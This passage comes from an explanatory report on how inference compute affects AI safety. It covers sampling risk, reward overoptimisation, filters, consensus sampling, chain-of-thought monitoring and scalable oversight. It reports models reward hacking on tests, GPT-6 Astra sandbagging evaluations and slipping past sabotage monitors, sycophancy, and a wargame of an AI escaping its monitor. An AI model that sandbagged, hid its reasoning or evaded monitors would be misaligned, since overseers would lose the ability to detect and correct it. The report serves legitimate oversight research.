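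The distinction doesn't explain every bad result. When researchers requested more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 became more distracted and Claude Sonnet 4's answers about being switched off got worse. The kind of task matters too. The clearest gains came where the model had an explicit rule and the information to apply it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) describes a case without that information. Claude had to classify manipulated images using descriptions from another model that the manipulation could fool. More reasoning did not make Claude's answers more robust, presumably because the descriptions were already wrong.

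Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and results differed even between models of the same generation, so a developer can't assume that a new model will behave more safely at a higher effort setting. Gema and colleagues recommend testing safety across the full range of reasoning lengths. Attempts that run unusually short or long for their setting are worth examining separately, because OpenAI's models were more vulnerable in both cases.

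## What happens to rare unsafe outputs when a system draws many?

Suppose a model produces an unsafe output once in 1,000 runs, such as a command that deletes a customer's records, and a system runs the model 1,000 times. Whether the extra runs make harm more likely depends on what the system does with the outputs. If it acts on all of them and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe act is

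1 − 0.999^1,000

or about 63%. This is the coverage formula again, with a harmful output in place of a correct one.

The system could instead use a scorer to pick one output and act only on that. If the score is unrelated to safety, the chance of acting on an unsafe output stays at 0.1%, the same as for a single run. If unsafe outputs always score highest, one unsafe output among the 1,000 is enough, and the chance is again 63%. If unsafe outputs always score lowest, harm is almost impossible, because the scorer would pick an unsafe output only if all 1,000 were unsafe.

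| What the system does | 1 output | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on all outputs | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| Acts on one, score unrelated to safety | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Acts on one, unsafe outputs score highest | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| Acts on one, unsafe outputs score lowest | 0.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

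The top and third rows have the same numbers, but the system in the third row is worse. Acting on 1,000 outputs can complete 1,000 tasks, each with a 0.1% risk. Picking one output from 1,000 uses the same amount of compute to complete a single task, and the full 63% risk falls on that task.

The figures in the table also apply only if each run fails by chance. If a model instead always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others, the risk for a random prompt stays at 0.1% however many outputs the system draws.

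### Failures too rare for a small test

A test with 100 runs would miss a one-in-1,000 failure about 90% of the time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 313 harmful questions without trying to get around their refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B picked the most likely token at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each question, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the questions. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

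Another model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes add up over so many answers. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions even if the tested model never gave a harmful one. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made this mistake less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

To measure rare failures with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which they create by altering its internal activity as it writes. They then correct for the change:

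estimated risk = average of h × p/q

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, p is the probability that the original model would write the answer, and q is the probability that the unsafe version would. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate a risk of about one in 10,000, which 500 ordinary samples would miss 95% of the time. But it requires access to the model's internals, and even innocent rewording of a question can change the risk by several orders of magnitude.

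In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address how risk varies between questions. They estimate each question's risk in a small test, then use the highest estimates to forecast the highest risk among up to 1,000 times as many questions.

### Optimising against an imperfect scorer

Best-of-N is a form of optimisation, because a larger N makes the selected output depend more on the scorer, including the scorer's mistakes. Let u be an output's rank by score among everything the model might write, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Best-of-N selects an output of rank u

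N × u^(N−1)

times as often as a single run produces it, because the other N − 1 outputs must all score lower. For the very highest scores, this factor is N.

Researchers summarise the overall shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the average logarithm of that factor over the outputs that best-of-N selects. The average of log u over those outputs is −1/N, so the divergence is

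log N − (N − 1)/N

using natural logarithms. This is the exact value if no two outputs have the same score. For real text it is an upper bound, though usually a very close one, according to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024).

The bound on the divergence is 1.4 for N = 10, 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Although it grows slowly, it does little to limit how often rare outputs appear. A rise in unsafe outputs from 0.1% to 63% requires a divergence of only 3.7, which is well within the bound for best-of-1,000.

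In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how selecting answers with an imperfect scorer affects their quality. The scorers were reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used them to select answers, and graded those answers with the large model.

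As N grew, the grade first rose and then fell, although the small models' scores kept rising. The grade followed a simple curve:

R = d × (α − β × d)

Here R is the gain in the grade, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that value. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data led to better grades.

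If the peak is at d = 2, for example, N is about 150 there. At N = 10,000 the system still keeps about 80% of the peak gain, and it would lose all of it only at about N = 24 million. Average quality can therefore decline slowly, but a rare, very harmful output may not show up in the average. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard and again found that quality can level off or fall under strong optimisation.

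Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when the decline starts. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of both kinds follow bell curves, and correct answers have the higher mean but wrong ones vary more. With few draws, the higher mean usually decides the result. With many, the wider spread produces more extreme scores, so a wrong answer wins. The turning point is roughly

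N* = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1.0 and 1.3, N* is about 260. Lowering the larger standard deviation to 1.2 raises N* to about 270,000, so a developer would need to know the spread of the scores very precisely to predict the turning point. The formula also ignores how common each kind of answer is, so it is less accurate when wrong answers are very rare.

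Yano and colleagues scored the answers from *Large Language Monkeys* with six reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. A reward model that usually picks the correct answer from a pair may therefore still fail when it has to pick from thousands, and a test that compares two answers at a time can miss this problem.

The paper also proposes a stopping rule that doesn't require marked answers. After at least 32 draws, the rule fits two bell curves to the scores and stops sampling once it estimates that more draws will lower accuracy. It improved accuracy and saved compute on problems where accuracy declined as N grew, but didn't improve accuracy where more draws kept helping.

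### How a filter and a scorer fail together

A developer can put a safety filter before the scorer, so that the scorer only ranks outputs that pass. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* that this can still fail, because filters let some unsafe outputs through and the scorer may rank those above the safe ones. They use "safety hacking" to mean returning an output that passes the filter but is unsafe. If no output passes, the system returns nothing, which doesn't count as a failure.

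Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe output can. The system then fails whenever it draws at least one of them, which happens 63% of the time with 100 draws and 99% of the time with 500. If the filter let through a tenth as many of these outputs, the system would still reach the same risk with about ten times as many draws.

Unsafe outputs don't need a high average score for this to happen. In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39% of outputs were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. Safe outputs had an average score of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Unsafe outputs averaged only 0.2, but their standard deviation was 1.0.

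Among outputs scoring above 0.8, safe ones are about 70 times as common as unsafe ones. A score of 1.8 is five standard deviations above the mean for safe outputs but only 1.6 above the mean for unsafe ones, so unsafe outputs are thousands of times as common above that score. As the system draws more outputs, the highest score is more likely to fall in the range where most outputs are unsafe. In the simulation, the failure rate rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192, while choosing at random among the outputs that passed kept it near the original rate.

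With real models, the increase was much smaller. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 714 harmful prompts. They filtered the answers with Meta's Llama Guard 3 and ranked the remaining ones with the Beaver reward model. They used a separate classifier to determine which answers were actually unsafe, so its mistakes also affect the results.

| Scorer and draws | No safe answer passed the filter | An unsafe answer outscored the safe ones | Total failures |
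|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver, 1 draw | – | – | 9.1% |
| Beaver, 256 draws | 1.6% | 11.7% | 13.4% |
| Skywork, 256 draws | 1.6% | 5.3% | 6.8% |

Wachi and colleagues also ranked the same answers, after the same filter, with another reward model, Skywork. With Skywork, more draws made the system safer, so the difference came entirely from the ranking. This result may not hold at much larger N, because an unusual unsafe answer might still get an extreme score.

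Their proposed correction, constrained pessimistic sampling, doesn't always return the highest-scoring answer. It caps the scores and draws at random from the answers that passed the filter, giving more weight to higher scores. Let κ be the share of unsafe outputs among those that pass. The chance of returning an unsafe one is then at most

κ + √((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ))

C measures how strongly the weights favour some outputs over others, and it is 1 for a purely random choice. The developer can set a limit on C that holds for any N. With κ at 1% and C at 2, the risk is at most about 11%, whereas under best-of-N it can approach 100%.

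This method can't detect the unsafe outputs that the filter let through, and it can still give them extra weight if they score well. It also isn't always safer than picking the highest-scoring output. With Skywork and 256 draws, it failed 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for picking the highest score. A better filter would reduce κ directly. The analysis covers only independent draws that the system filters and ranks once. Wachi and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that tree search and agents could make the problem worse by repeatedly steering new outputs towards high scores.

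### When voting lowers the risk

A system can also require several outputs to agree before it acts. Suppose three models each give the wrong verdict on 5% of proposed actions, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if two or three of them are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³

or about 0.7%. Five such models would be wrong about 0.1% of the time. If the models always make the same errors, the majority is still wrong 5% of the time, however many vote.

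Most real cases probably lie in between. In a simple model, all the voters give the same verdict on a share c of the cases and make independent errors on the rest, so the correlation between their errors is also c.

| Correlation between errors | Majority of three is wrong | Limit with very many voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 0.39 | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |

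An experiment described earlier found a correlation of 0.39 among nine judge models. At that level, three votes cut the error rate by about half, and further votes add little.

For rare failures, independence makes an even larger difference. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, and each instance has a one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly approving an unsafe act in each decision. With one instance per decision, the chance of at least one unsafe act is 63%. A majority vote of three independent instances would reduce that chance to 0.3% with three times the compute. If the instances always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 63% despite the extra compute.

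For dangerous actions, a developer could require approval from all three models. If the models err independently and each wrongly approves 5% of unsafe actions, all three would approve only about 1 in 8,000 unsafe actions. But if each model also wrongly rejects 5% of safe actions, the system would block 14% of them.

### Consensus sampling

Voting works for yes-or-no decisions, but two models rarely write exactly the same program or essay. Inspecting the output can also miss dangers, because a program can hide a security flaw and a picture can carry a secret message. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses a language model's ability to calculate how likely it would have been to write a given text. If a trusted model would have written the text about as often as an untrusted one, the untrusted model has added little danger.

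The algorithm takes k models and assumes that s of them are safe, without knowing which ones.

1. It picks one of the k models at random and draws an output.
2. It calculates the probability that each model would have given this output.
3. It divides the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k. The result is the chance that it accepts the output.
4. If it rejects the output, it starts again. After R rejections it abstains, which means that it returns no answer.

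Suppose two of three models are safe. If all three would write an output equally often, the algorithm always accepts it. But suppose the unsafe model writes a certain program with a hidden flaw half the time, while each safe model would write it once in a million times. The average probability of writing the program across all three models is about one in six, so the algorithm accepts it with probability about 6 in a million.

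In each round, the chance of returning a particular output is the chance of drawing it times the chance of accepting it. In that product, the average over all k models cancels out, leaving the average of the s lowest probabilities, which here is one in a million. That average can't be higher than the average for the safe models, whichever ones those are. Over R rounds, the risk is therefore at most R times the average risk of the safest s models. With ten rounds, the system would return the flawed program at most once in 100,000 times, even though one model writes it half the time.

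This guarantee applies to any set of unsafe outputs, even if nobody has listed them in advance. It doesn't cover harms that can't be traced to particular outputs, such as harms to society or those that arise over several interactions. It is useful only if the safe models almost never produce the unsafe outputs. Kalai (2025), in a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, suggests that today's models may have a 5% chance of giving in to an attempt to break their rules, and multiplying that by ten leaves almost no protection. He sees more promise in using the method against hidden flaws and secret messages, which a safe model should produce extremely rarely.

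How often the algorithm abstains depends on the overlap among the safe models. The overlap is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each output. It ranges from 0 for models that share no outputs to 1 for identical models. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, the algorithm abstains at most 0.9^R of the time over R rounds, which is 35% for ten rounds and about 1% for 44. At this overlap, the risk never exceeds ten times that of the safe models, even with more than ten rounds.

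For long texts, the overlap can be tiny even between harmless models, because small differences in wording and punctuation add up. The algorithm would then almost always abstain. Models overlap more on short answers, and Kalai and colleagues suggest training models to stay close to a common, less capable one. However, models trained differently are more likely to fail independently but less likely to write the same things.

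A small experiment with consensus sampling used three sources of images, one of which hid a 20-digit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would have returned such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 trials, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. However, the two safe sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely. With only 30 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%.

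The guarantee covers one prompt at a time. If each answer has a risk of one in 100,000, 1,000 answers have a combined risk of about 1%. The method offers no protection if too few of the models are safe, and a user can't easily check how many are. Each round requires one model to write an output and all the others to calculate its probability, so the method uses more compute than generating a single answer.

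*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises the algorithm for abstaining too often and for being vulnerable when unsafe models work together. Such models can make the algorithm less likely to accept safe outputs by giving those outputs very low probabilities. The paper proposes a version that never abstains. After R rejections, it returns one of the rejected outputs, chosen with a formula meant to limit the unsafe models' influence.

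The proposal's proof treats the added risk as negligible because the chance of R rejections in a row shrinks exponentially with R. But if the overlap is tiny, that chance stays close to 100% for any practical number of rounds. If each round has a one-in-a-million chance of accepting an output, ten rounds will almost always end in rejection, and the system will return an output that the original guarantee doesn't cover.

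## Does oversight become easier or harder?

Consensus sampling limits the risk from a bad output without anyone having to understand it, but it would almost always abstain on a text as long as the record of an agent's work. To oversee an agent, a person or another model usually has to read what it wrote and did. Longer reasoning gives the overseer more evidence but takes longer to read.

### Why hard tasks leave readable reasoning

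Monitorability is how well an observer can use a model's reasoning and actions to predict or detect properties of its behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a test. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why reasoning models should be fairly monitorable on hard tasks.

Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, even when the model draws on what it computed for previous tokens. To bring a result from the last layer back to the first, the model has to write a token and read it as input. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory.

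If each layer of the invented 80-layer model from the first section can carry out one step, a calculation with 1,000 dependent steps needs at least 13 passes through the model, with 12 written tokens between them. Real models write far more than this minimum. So the architecture guarantees only a little text, and much of what a monitor reads may be there only because models tend to write out their reasoning.

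The reasoning text is usually understandable because models learn from human writing and mostly keep using words in their ordinary sense. Before exploiting a flaw in a test, models have written phrases such as "Let's hack". A monitor can catch such phrases even if the action itself looks innocent.

But the chain of thought can omit important reasoning. A model might write out the difficult part of a task but make a harmful choice in its activations, the internal numbers that readers don't see. The classifier described earlier, which predicted refusals before any reasoning was written, suggests that models make some choices this way. Some dangerous actions, such as deleting files that an agent can already access, also need very little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore treat a harmless-looking chain of thought as weak evidence of safety, especially on easy tasks.

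Training can also make the written reasoning less informative. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer doesn't specifically encourage legible reasoning. Rewarding reasoning that looks safe may be worse, because the model could learn to write acceptable text without changing what it does. A length penalty could lead the model to leave out important steps.

### How OpenAI measured monitorability

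OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests across 24 environments. In some tests, the researchers changed the model's environment, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether a monitor could tell from the model's reasoning that the change had affected the answer. Others used problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs one of a few theorems, and the monitor had to identify the steps the model took. The rest asked the monitor to predict outcomes that the researchers could measure reliably, such as cheating on a programming task.

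The main score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of cases at random scores 0.25.

OpenAI found that raising a model's reasoning effort made it easier to monitor. The researchers changed the effort setting directly, which avoids the problem with naturally long answers described earlier. In almost every test, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the actions and final output.

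Most of OpenAI's models were fairly monitorable overall, but monitors did very badly on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Agreeing with someone may take so little reasoning that a model can do it without writing any down.

The researchers could also learn more about a finished answer by asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint. This helped most at low reasoning effort. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply without the new chain of thought, so the models revealed more in their reasoning than in their replies. An overseer can limit the extra inference by asking these questions only in suspicious cases.

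### A smaller model that reasons for longer

The same study contains the most direct test of whether a weaker model that thinks for longer is easier to oversee. OpenAI pretrained a family of models with amounts of compute spanning two orders of magnitude, then trained each one with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks. The researchers ran every model at many levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability at equal capability. They measured capability as the average success rate on GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and a set of programming-contest problems.

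In general, a smaller model at higher effort could match a larger model at low effort and was easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation per token, so more of its reasoning can happen in its activations.

The researchers also compared two ways to use additional inference compute: letting the larger model reason somewhat longer, or switching to a smaller model that writes many more tokens. For the same compute, the smaller model was slightly less capable but had what OpenAI describes as "far more monitorability". OpenAI calls this loss of capability a "monitorability tax", and also uses the term for the extra inference compute that the smaller model needs to match the larger one at low effort.

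The announcement gives no overall figure for the gain in monitorability or the extra compute. The earlier GPQA comparison gives a rough estimate of the compute. The smaller model, which had a tenth of the training compute and 3.2 times fewer parameters, used about 4.5 times as much inference compute as the larger one.

A monitor also has to read those tokens, and reading a token takes about as much compute as writing one. Suppose the monitor is the same size as the smaller model. If the larger model uses 1 unit of compute to write its answer, the monitor uses about 0.3 to read it, for a total of 1.3. The smaller model uses 4.5 units to write its answer and the monitor uses another 4.5 to read it, for a total of 9. With monitoring, the smaller model therefore needs almost seven times as much compute as the larger one, compared with 4.5 times without it. These numbers come from other models,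 so they show only how large the difference might be.

OpenAI lists several reasons for caution. It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model's results didn't fit with the others', possibly by chance. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the smaller models might do worse on unfamiliar work. The comparison also ignored waiting time. Since the comparison tested single models, it can't show whether a group of small models would be easier to oversee than one large one.

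### Control over the reasoning text

A monitor could fail if a model learned to shape its chain of thought to mislead readers. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tests this ability, which the researchers call controllability. They paired more than 13,000 ordinary test questions with instructions about the reasoning, such as writing it entirely in lowercase.

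The 13 models tested followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Many produced reasoning that identified the failure, then continued to fail. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised compliance only slightly.

Among open models, larger ones had more control over their text, though the effect weakened at the largest sizes. Models had less control when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning also reduced control, by more than a factor of ten over the training of one 7-billion-parameter model. A smaller model at high reasoning effort should therefore have less control than a larger model at low effort, which fits the monitorability results.

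Length alone could explain part of the decline. If a model follows an instruction in 99% of its sentences, and its slips are independent, it gets through 10 sentences without a slip 90% of the time but 100 sentences only 37% of the time. The decline would still help a monitor, which may need only one revealing sentence.

Following a style instruction is only a stand-in for deliberate concealment. OpenAI notes that a better test would use models that already pursue a bad goal and have a reason to hide it. The researchers also don't know why control was so low, so they can't predict whether it will stay low.

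### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to the news site Forkast, the controllability score rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid messages inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may therefore be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This would be consistent with the argument from working memory.

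The decline doesn't seem to depend entirely on telling the model to hide. The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Astra's system card, OpenAI's detailed safety report, as saying that the standard monitorability tests also showed a decrease. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes another passage saying that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's "across most output token lengths". So a developer can't assume that a longer chain of thought will make up for monitorability lost by changing models, although longer reasoning may still help within one model.

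OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Lower monitorability makes this result harder to interpret, because the number of flags would also halve if the monitor caught half as large a share of the misbehaviour. Monitors can see actions as well as reasoning, so missed cases probably don't explain the whole drop, but the number of flags alone can't distinguish better behaviour from missed cases.

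The same problem affects other measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a measure of how often the model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the section to emphasise that the measure counts only cases in which the model writes this reasoning down.

Astra's design has raised a further concern because OpenAI reportedly built it with looped Transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing a token (Fortune, 2026). If the hypothetical 80-layer model ran its layers ten times per token, it could do 800 dependent steps between tokens instead of 80. The 1,000-step calculation would then need only one written token along the way, not 12.

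Looping lets a model use more inference compute without writing more text. A token budget no longer shows how much serial reasoning a looped model has done, and no one can read the additional steps. The experts who spoke to Fortune worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

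For such a standard to work, developers would need comparable measurements. OpenAI has released data and code for many of its monitorability tests and added results to the system cards of several older models. A common test would at least show whether another developer's models follow the same trend.

### How much there is to read

If a run produces 50 million tokens of new text, at about three-quarters of a word per token, that is 37.5 million words. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need 2,500 hours to read it all, which is more than a year of full-time work.

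A run with a 50-million-token budget usually produces far fewer than 50 million tokens of new text, because the budget also counts context that the agent rereads. In the first section's example, the model reads 100,000 tokens and writes 2,000 in each call. At that ratio, 50 million tokens allow about 490 calls and just under a million new tokens, which a person could read in about 49 hours. The ratio varies between agents, and the overseer may also have to read the files and messages that the agent received.

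Even this smaller load is too much for people to read. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack on AISI's hardest network used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours. If 2% of those tokens were new text, one person would need about 73 hours to read it, so keeping pace with one agent would take nearly five people. At that rate, following the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main research platform would take about 140,000 people reading without a break.

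Another model can read the text much more cheaply. A single pass through a million tokens costs about $5 at Claude Opus 5's full input price, compared with $4,900 for 49 hours of an expert's time at the $100 an hour assumed earlier. OpenAI now uses automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers run Astra with tools, and describes the compute cost as significant.

People then have to deal with the cases the monitor flags, and long runs produce more false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless call in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 39% of runs with 490 calls. Korbak and colleagues point out that frequent false alarms are tolerable when the system can easily discard an action and sample a new one. A programming agent in a test environment can do this. False alarms are harder to tolerate when a person has to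 investigate each one, or when waiting for a decision would delay urgent work.

### More compute for the overseer

Monitors also improve with inference compute. When OpenAI had many models monitor GPT-5 Thinking, the larger and more capable ones generally did better, and reasoning models did better at higher reasoning effort. In a separate test that monitored o4-mini, extra reasoning helped the monitor more when it could read o4-mini's chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers. If models become less monitorable, overseers therefore also gain less from giving monitors more compute.

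Using many weak overseers in parallel has the same limits as the votes and joint approvals in the previous section. If one objection can block a program, adding reviewers also blocks more sound programs. Copies of one model may also all miss the same flaws.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the capability gap between overseer and overseen affects the result. Scalable oversight refers to methods by which weaker systems supervise stronger ones. The researchers set language models against each other in four games and gave each model separate skill ratings as an overseer and as an opponent. They used Elo ratings, the system from chess, in which the overseer's chance of winning is

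1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

An overseer with a rating equal to its opponent's wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time. The researchers then compared these ratings with general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. In their model, the rating is flat while a system is too weak to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off when further ability no longer helps.

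| Game | What the overseer does | How skill changes with general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one impostor | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | The judge improves, the debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for hidden flaws in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
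| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping | The monitor improves, the AI hardly does | 9.4% |

The debate result is the highest, but a judge who guesses is right half the time. Encouragingly, better judges were right more often, and better debaters were no more likely to win over the judge. The program-review game looks worse because attackers gained more from general ability than reviewers did. Stronger attackers did better because they more often wrote a flaw that worked and left the program's normal tests passing, not because they hid their flaws better.

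The percentages in the table come from fitted lines, and the actual games were sometimes less one-sided than those lines suggest. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers won only slightly more than half their games against the weakest reviewers. The settings were also artificial. Models played villains because they were instructed to, and in the wargames a third model decided what happened. That model tended to reuse details, and a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma appeared in 12% of its stories.

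### Overseeing in steps

Engels and colleagues also calculated whether a chain of overseers could close a large capability gap. In such a chain, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, and if that works, the stronger model becomes trusted and supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill in the game for both sides, and the overseer has a 200-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. An overseer supervising a system 500 points stronger overall is then 300 points behind in the game and succeeds 15% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 250 points, each overseer is only 50 points behind and succeeds 43% of the time, but the chance that both succeed is 18%.

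The chain works much better when overseers have a larger advantage over systems of equal general ability. With a 700-point advantage and a 1,000-point gap in general ability, direct supervision again succeeds 15% of the time, while six smaller steps succeed about 96% of the time each and 76% overall. If overseers have no advantage over systems of equal ability, a single step is best, because each extra step adds another chance to fail.

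Even a 76% success rate is poor for oversight that a developer may have to repeat. If each round fails with probability p, and one failure means a permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after n rounds is (1 − p)^n. This falls to one half after about 69 rounds if p is 1%, and after between two and three rounds if p is 24%.

The study compared different models without varying their inference compute, so it doesn't show how much a weak overseer could gain by reasoning longer. It also multiplied the chances at each step as if they were independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other, which could make the result better or worse.

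### Models that share mistakes

An overseer is most useful when it is right in the cases where the other model is wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often this happens. They started from a standard formula for the agreement between two models beyond what chance would produce:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

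Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of questions, and both are wrong on 1%. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 91%, k is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5%. The second model is then right on only 45% of the questions the first gets wrong, compared with 90% if their errors were independent. The researchers' version of the measure also depends on which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

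Researchers had nine models judge other models' answers to difficult questions without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, similarity and score still had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

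Using a judge from another developer may not solve the problem, especially with strong models. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even across developers. If the trend continues, adding a second strong model will catch fewer of the first one's errors than the two models' individual accuracy suggests. A weaker overseer might make more varied mistakes, but it would also be wrong more often.

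The researchers tested only open models from before 2025, and only on multiple-choice questions. They found correlations but did not show that making a judge less similar would improve its verdicts. The results concern mistakes in knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show whether strong models would miss the same acts of sabotage.

Differences between models also help when one trains another. In weak-to-strong training, a large model learns from a small model's answers. Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The large models started at 75.1% accuracy on average, and the small ones, already trained on each task, were at 79.2%. After learning from the small models' answers, the large ones reached 82.5%. They gained more on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes, so the small models were passing on knowledge as well as bringing out what the large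 ones already had.

### Nine agents working on supervision

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to improve weak-to-strong training with parallel scaling. Nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed training methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion.

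The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(student's result − teacher's result) / (student's best possible result − teacher's result)

If the teacher scores 60% and the student could reach 80% by learning from correct answers, a student that reaches 70% has recovered 0.5 of the gap. Two human researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap, which would put the student in this example at 64.6%. The nine agents then worked for five more days and recovered 0.97, which would put it at 79.4%.

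The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the training runs. The two people spent about 112 hours, assuming they worked eight-hour days. The comparison therefore shows what many cheap agents could add in less than a week, but it doesn't show that an agent-hour is worth more than a human hour. The agents also weren't independent, since they came from one model and read each other's results.

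Anthropic gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without this, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the humans. Prescribing a fixed sequence of work also reduced their progress, because agents that were free to choose tended to test an idea on a small scale before running a larger experiment.

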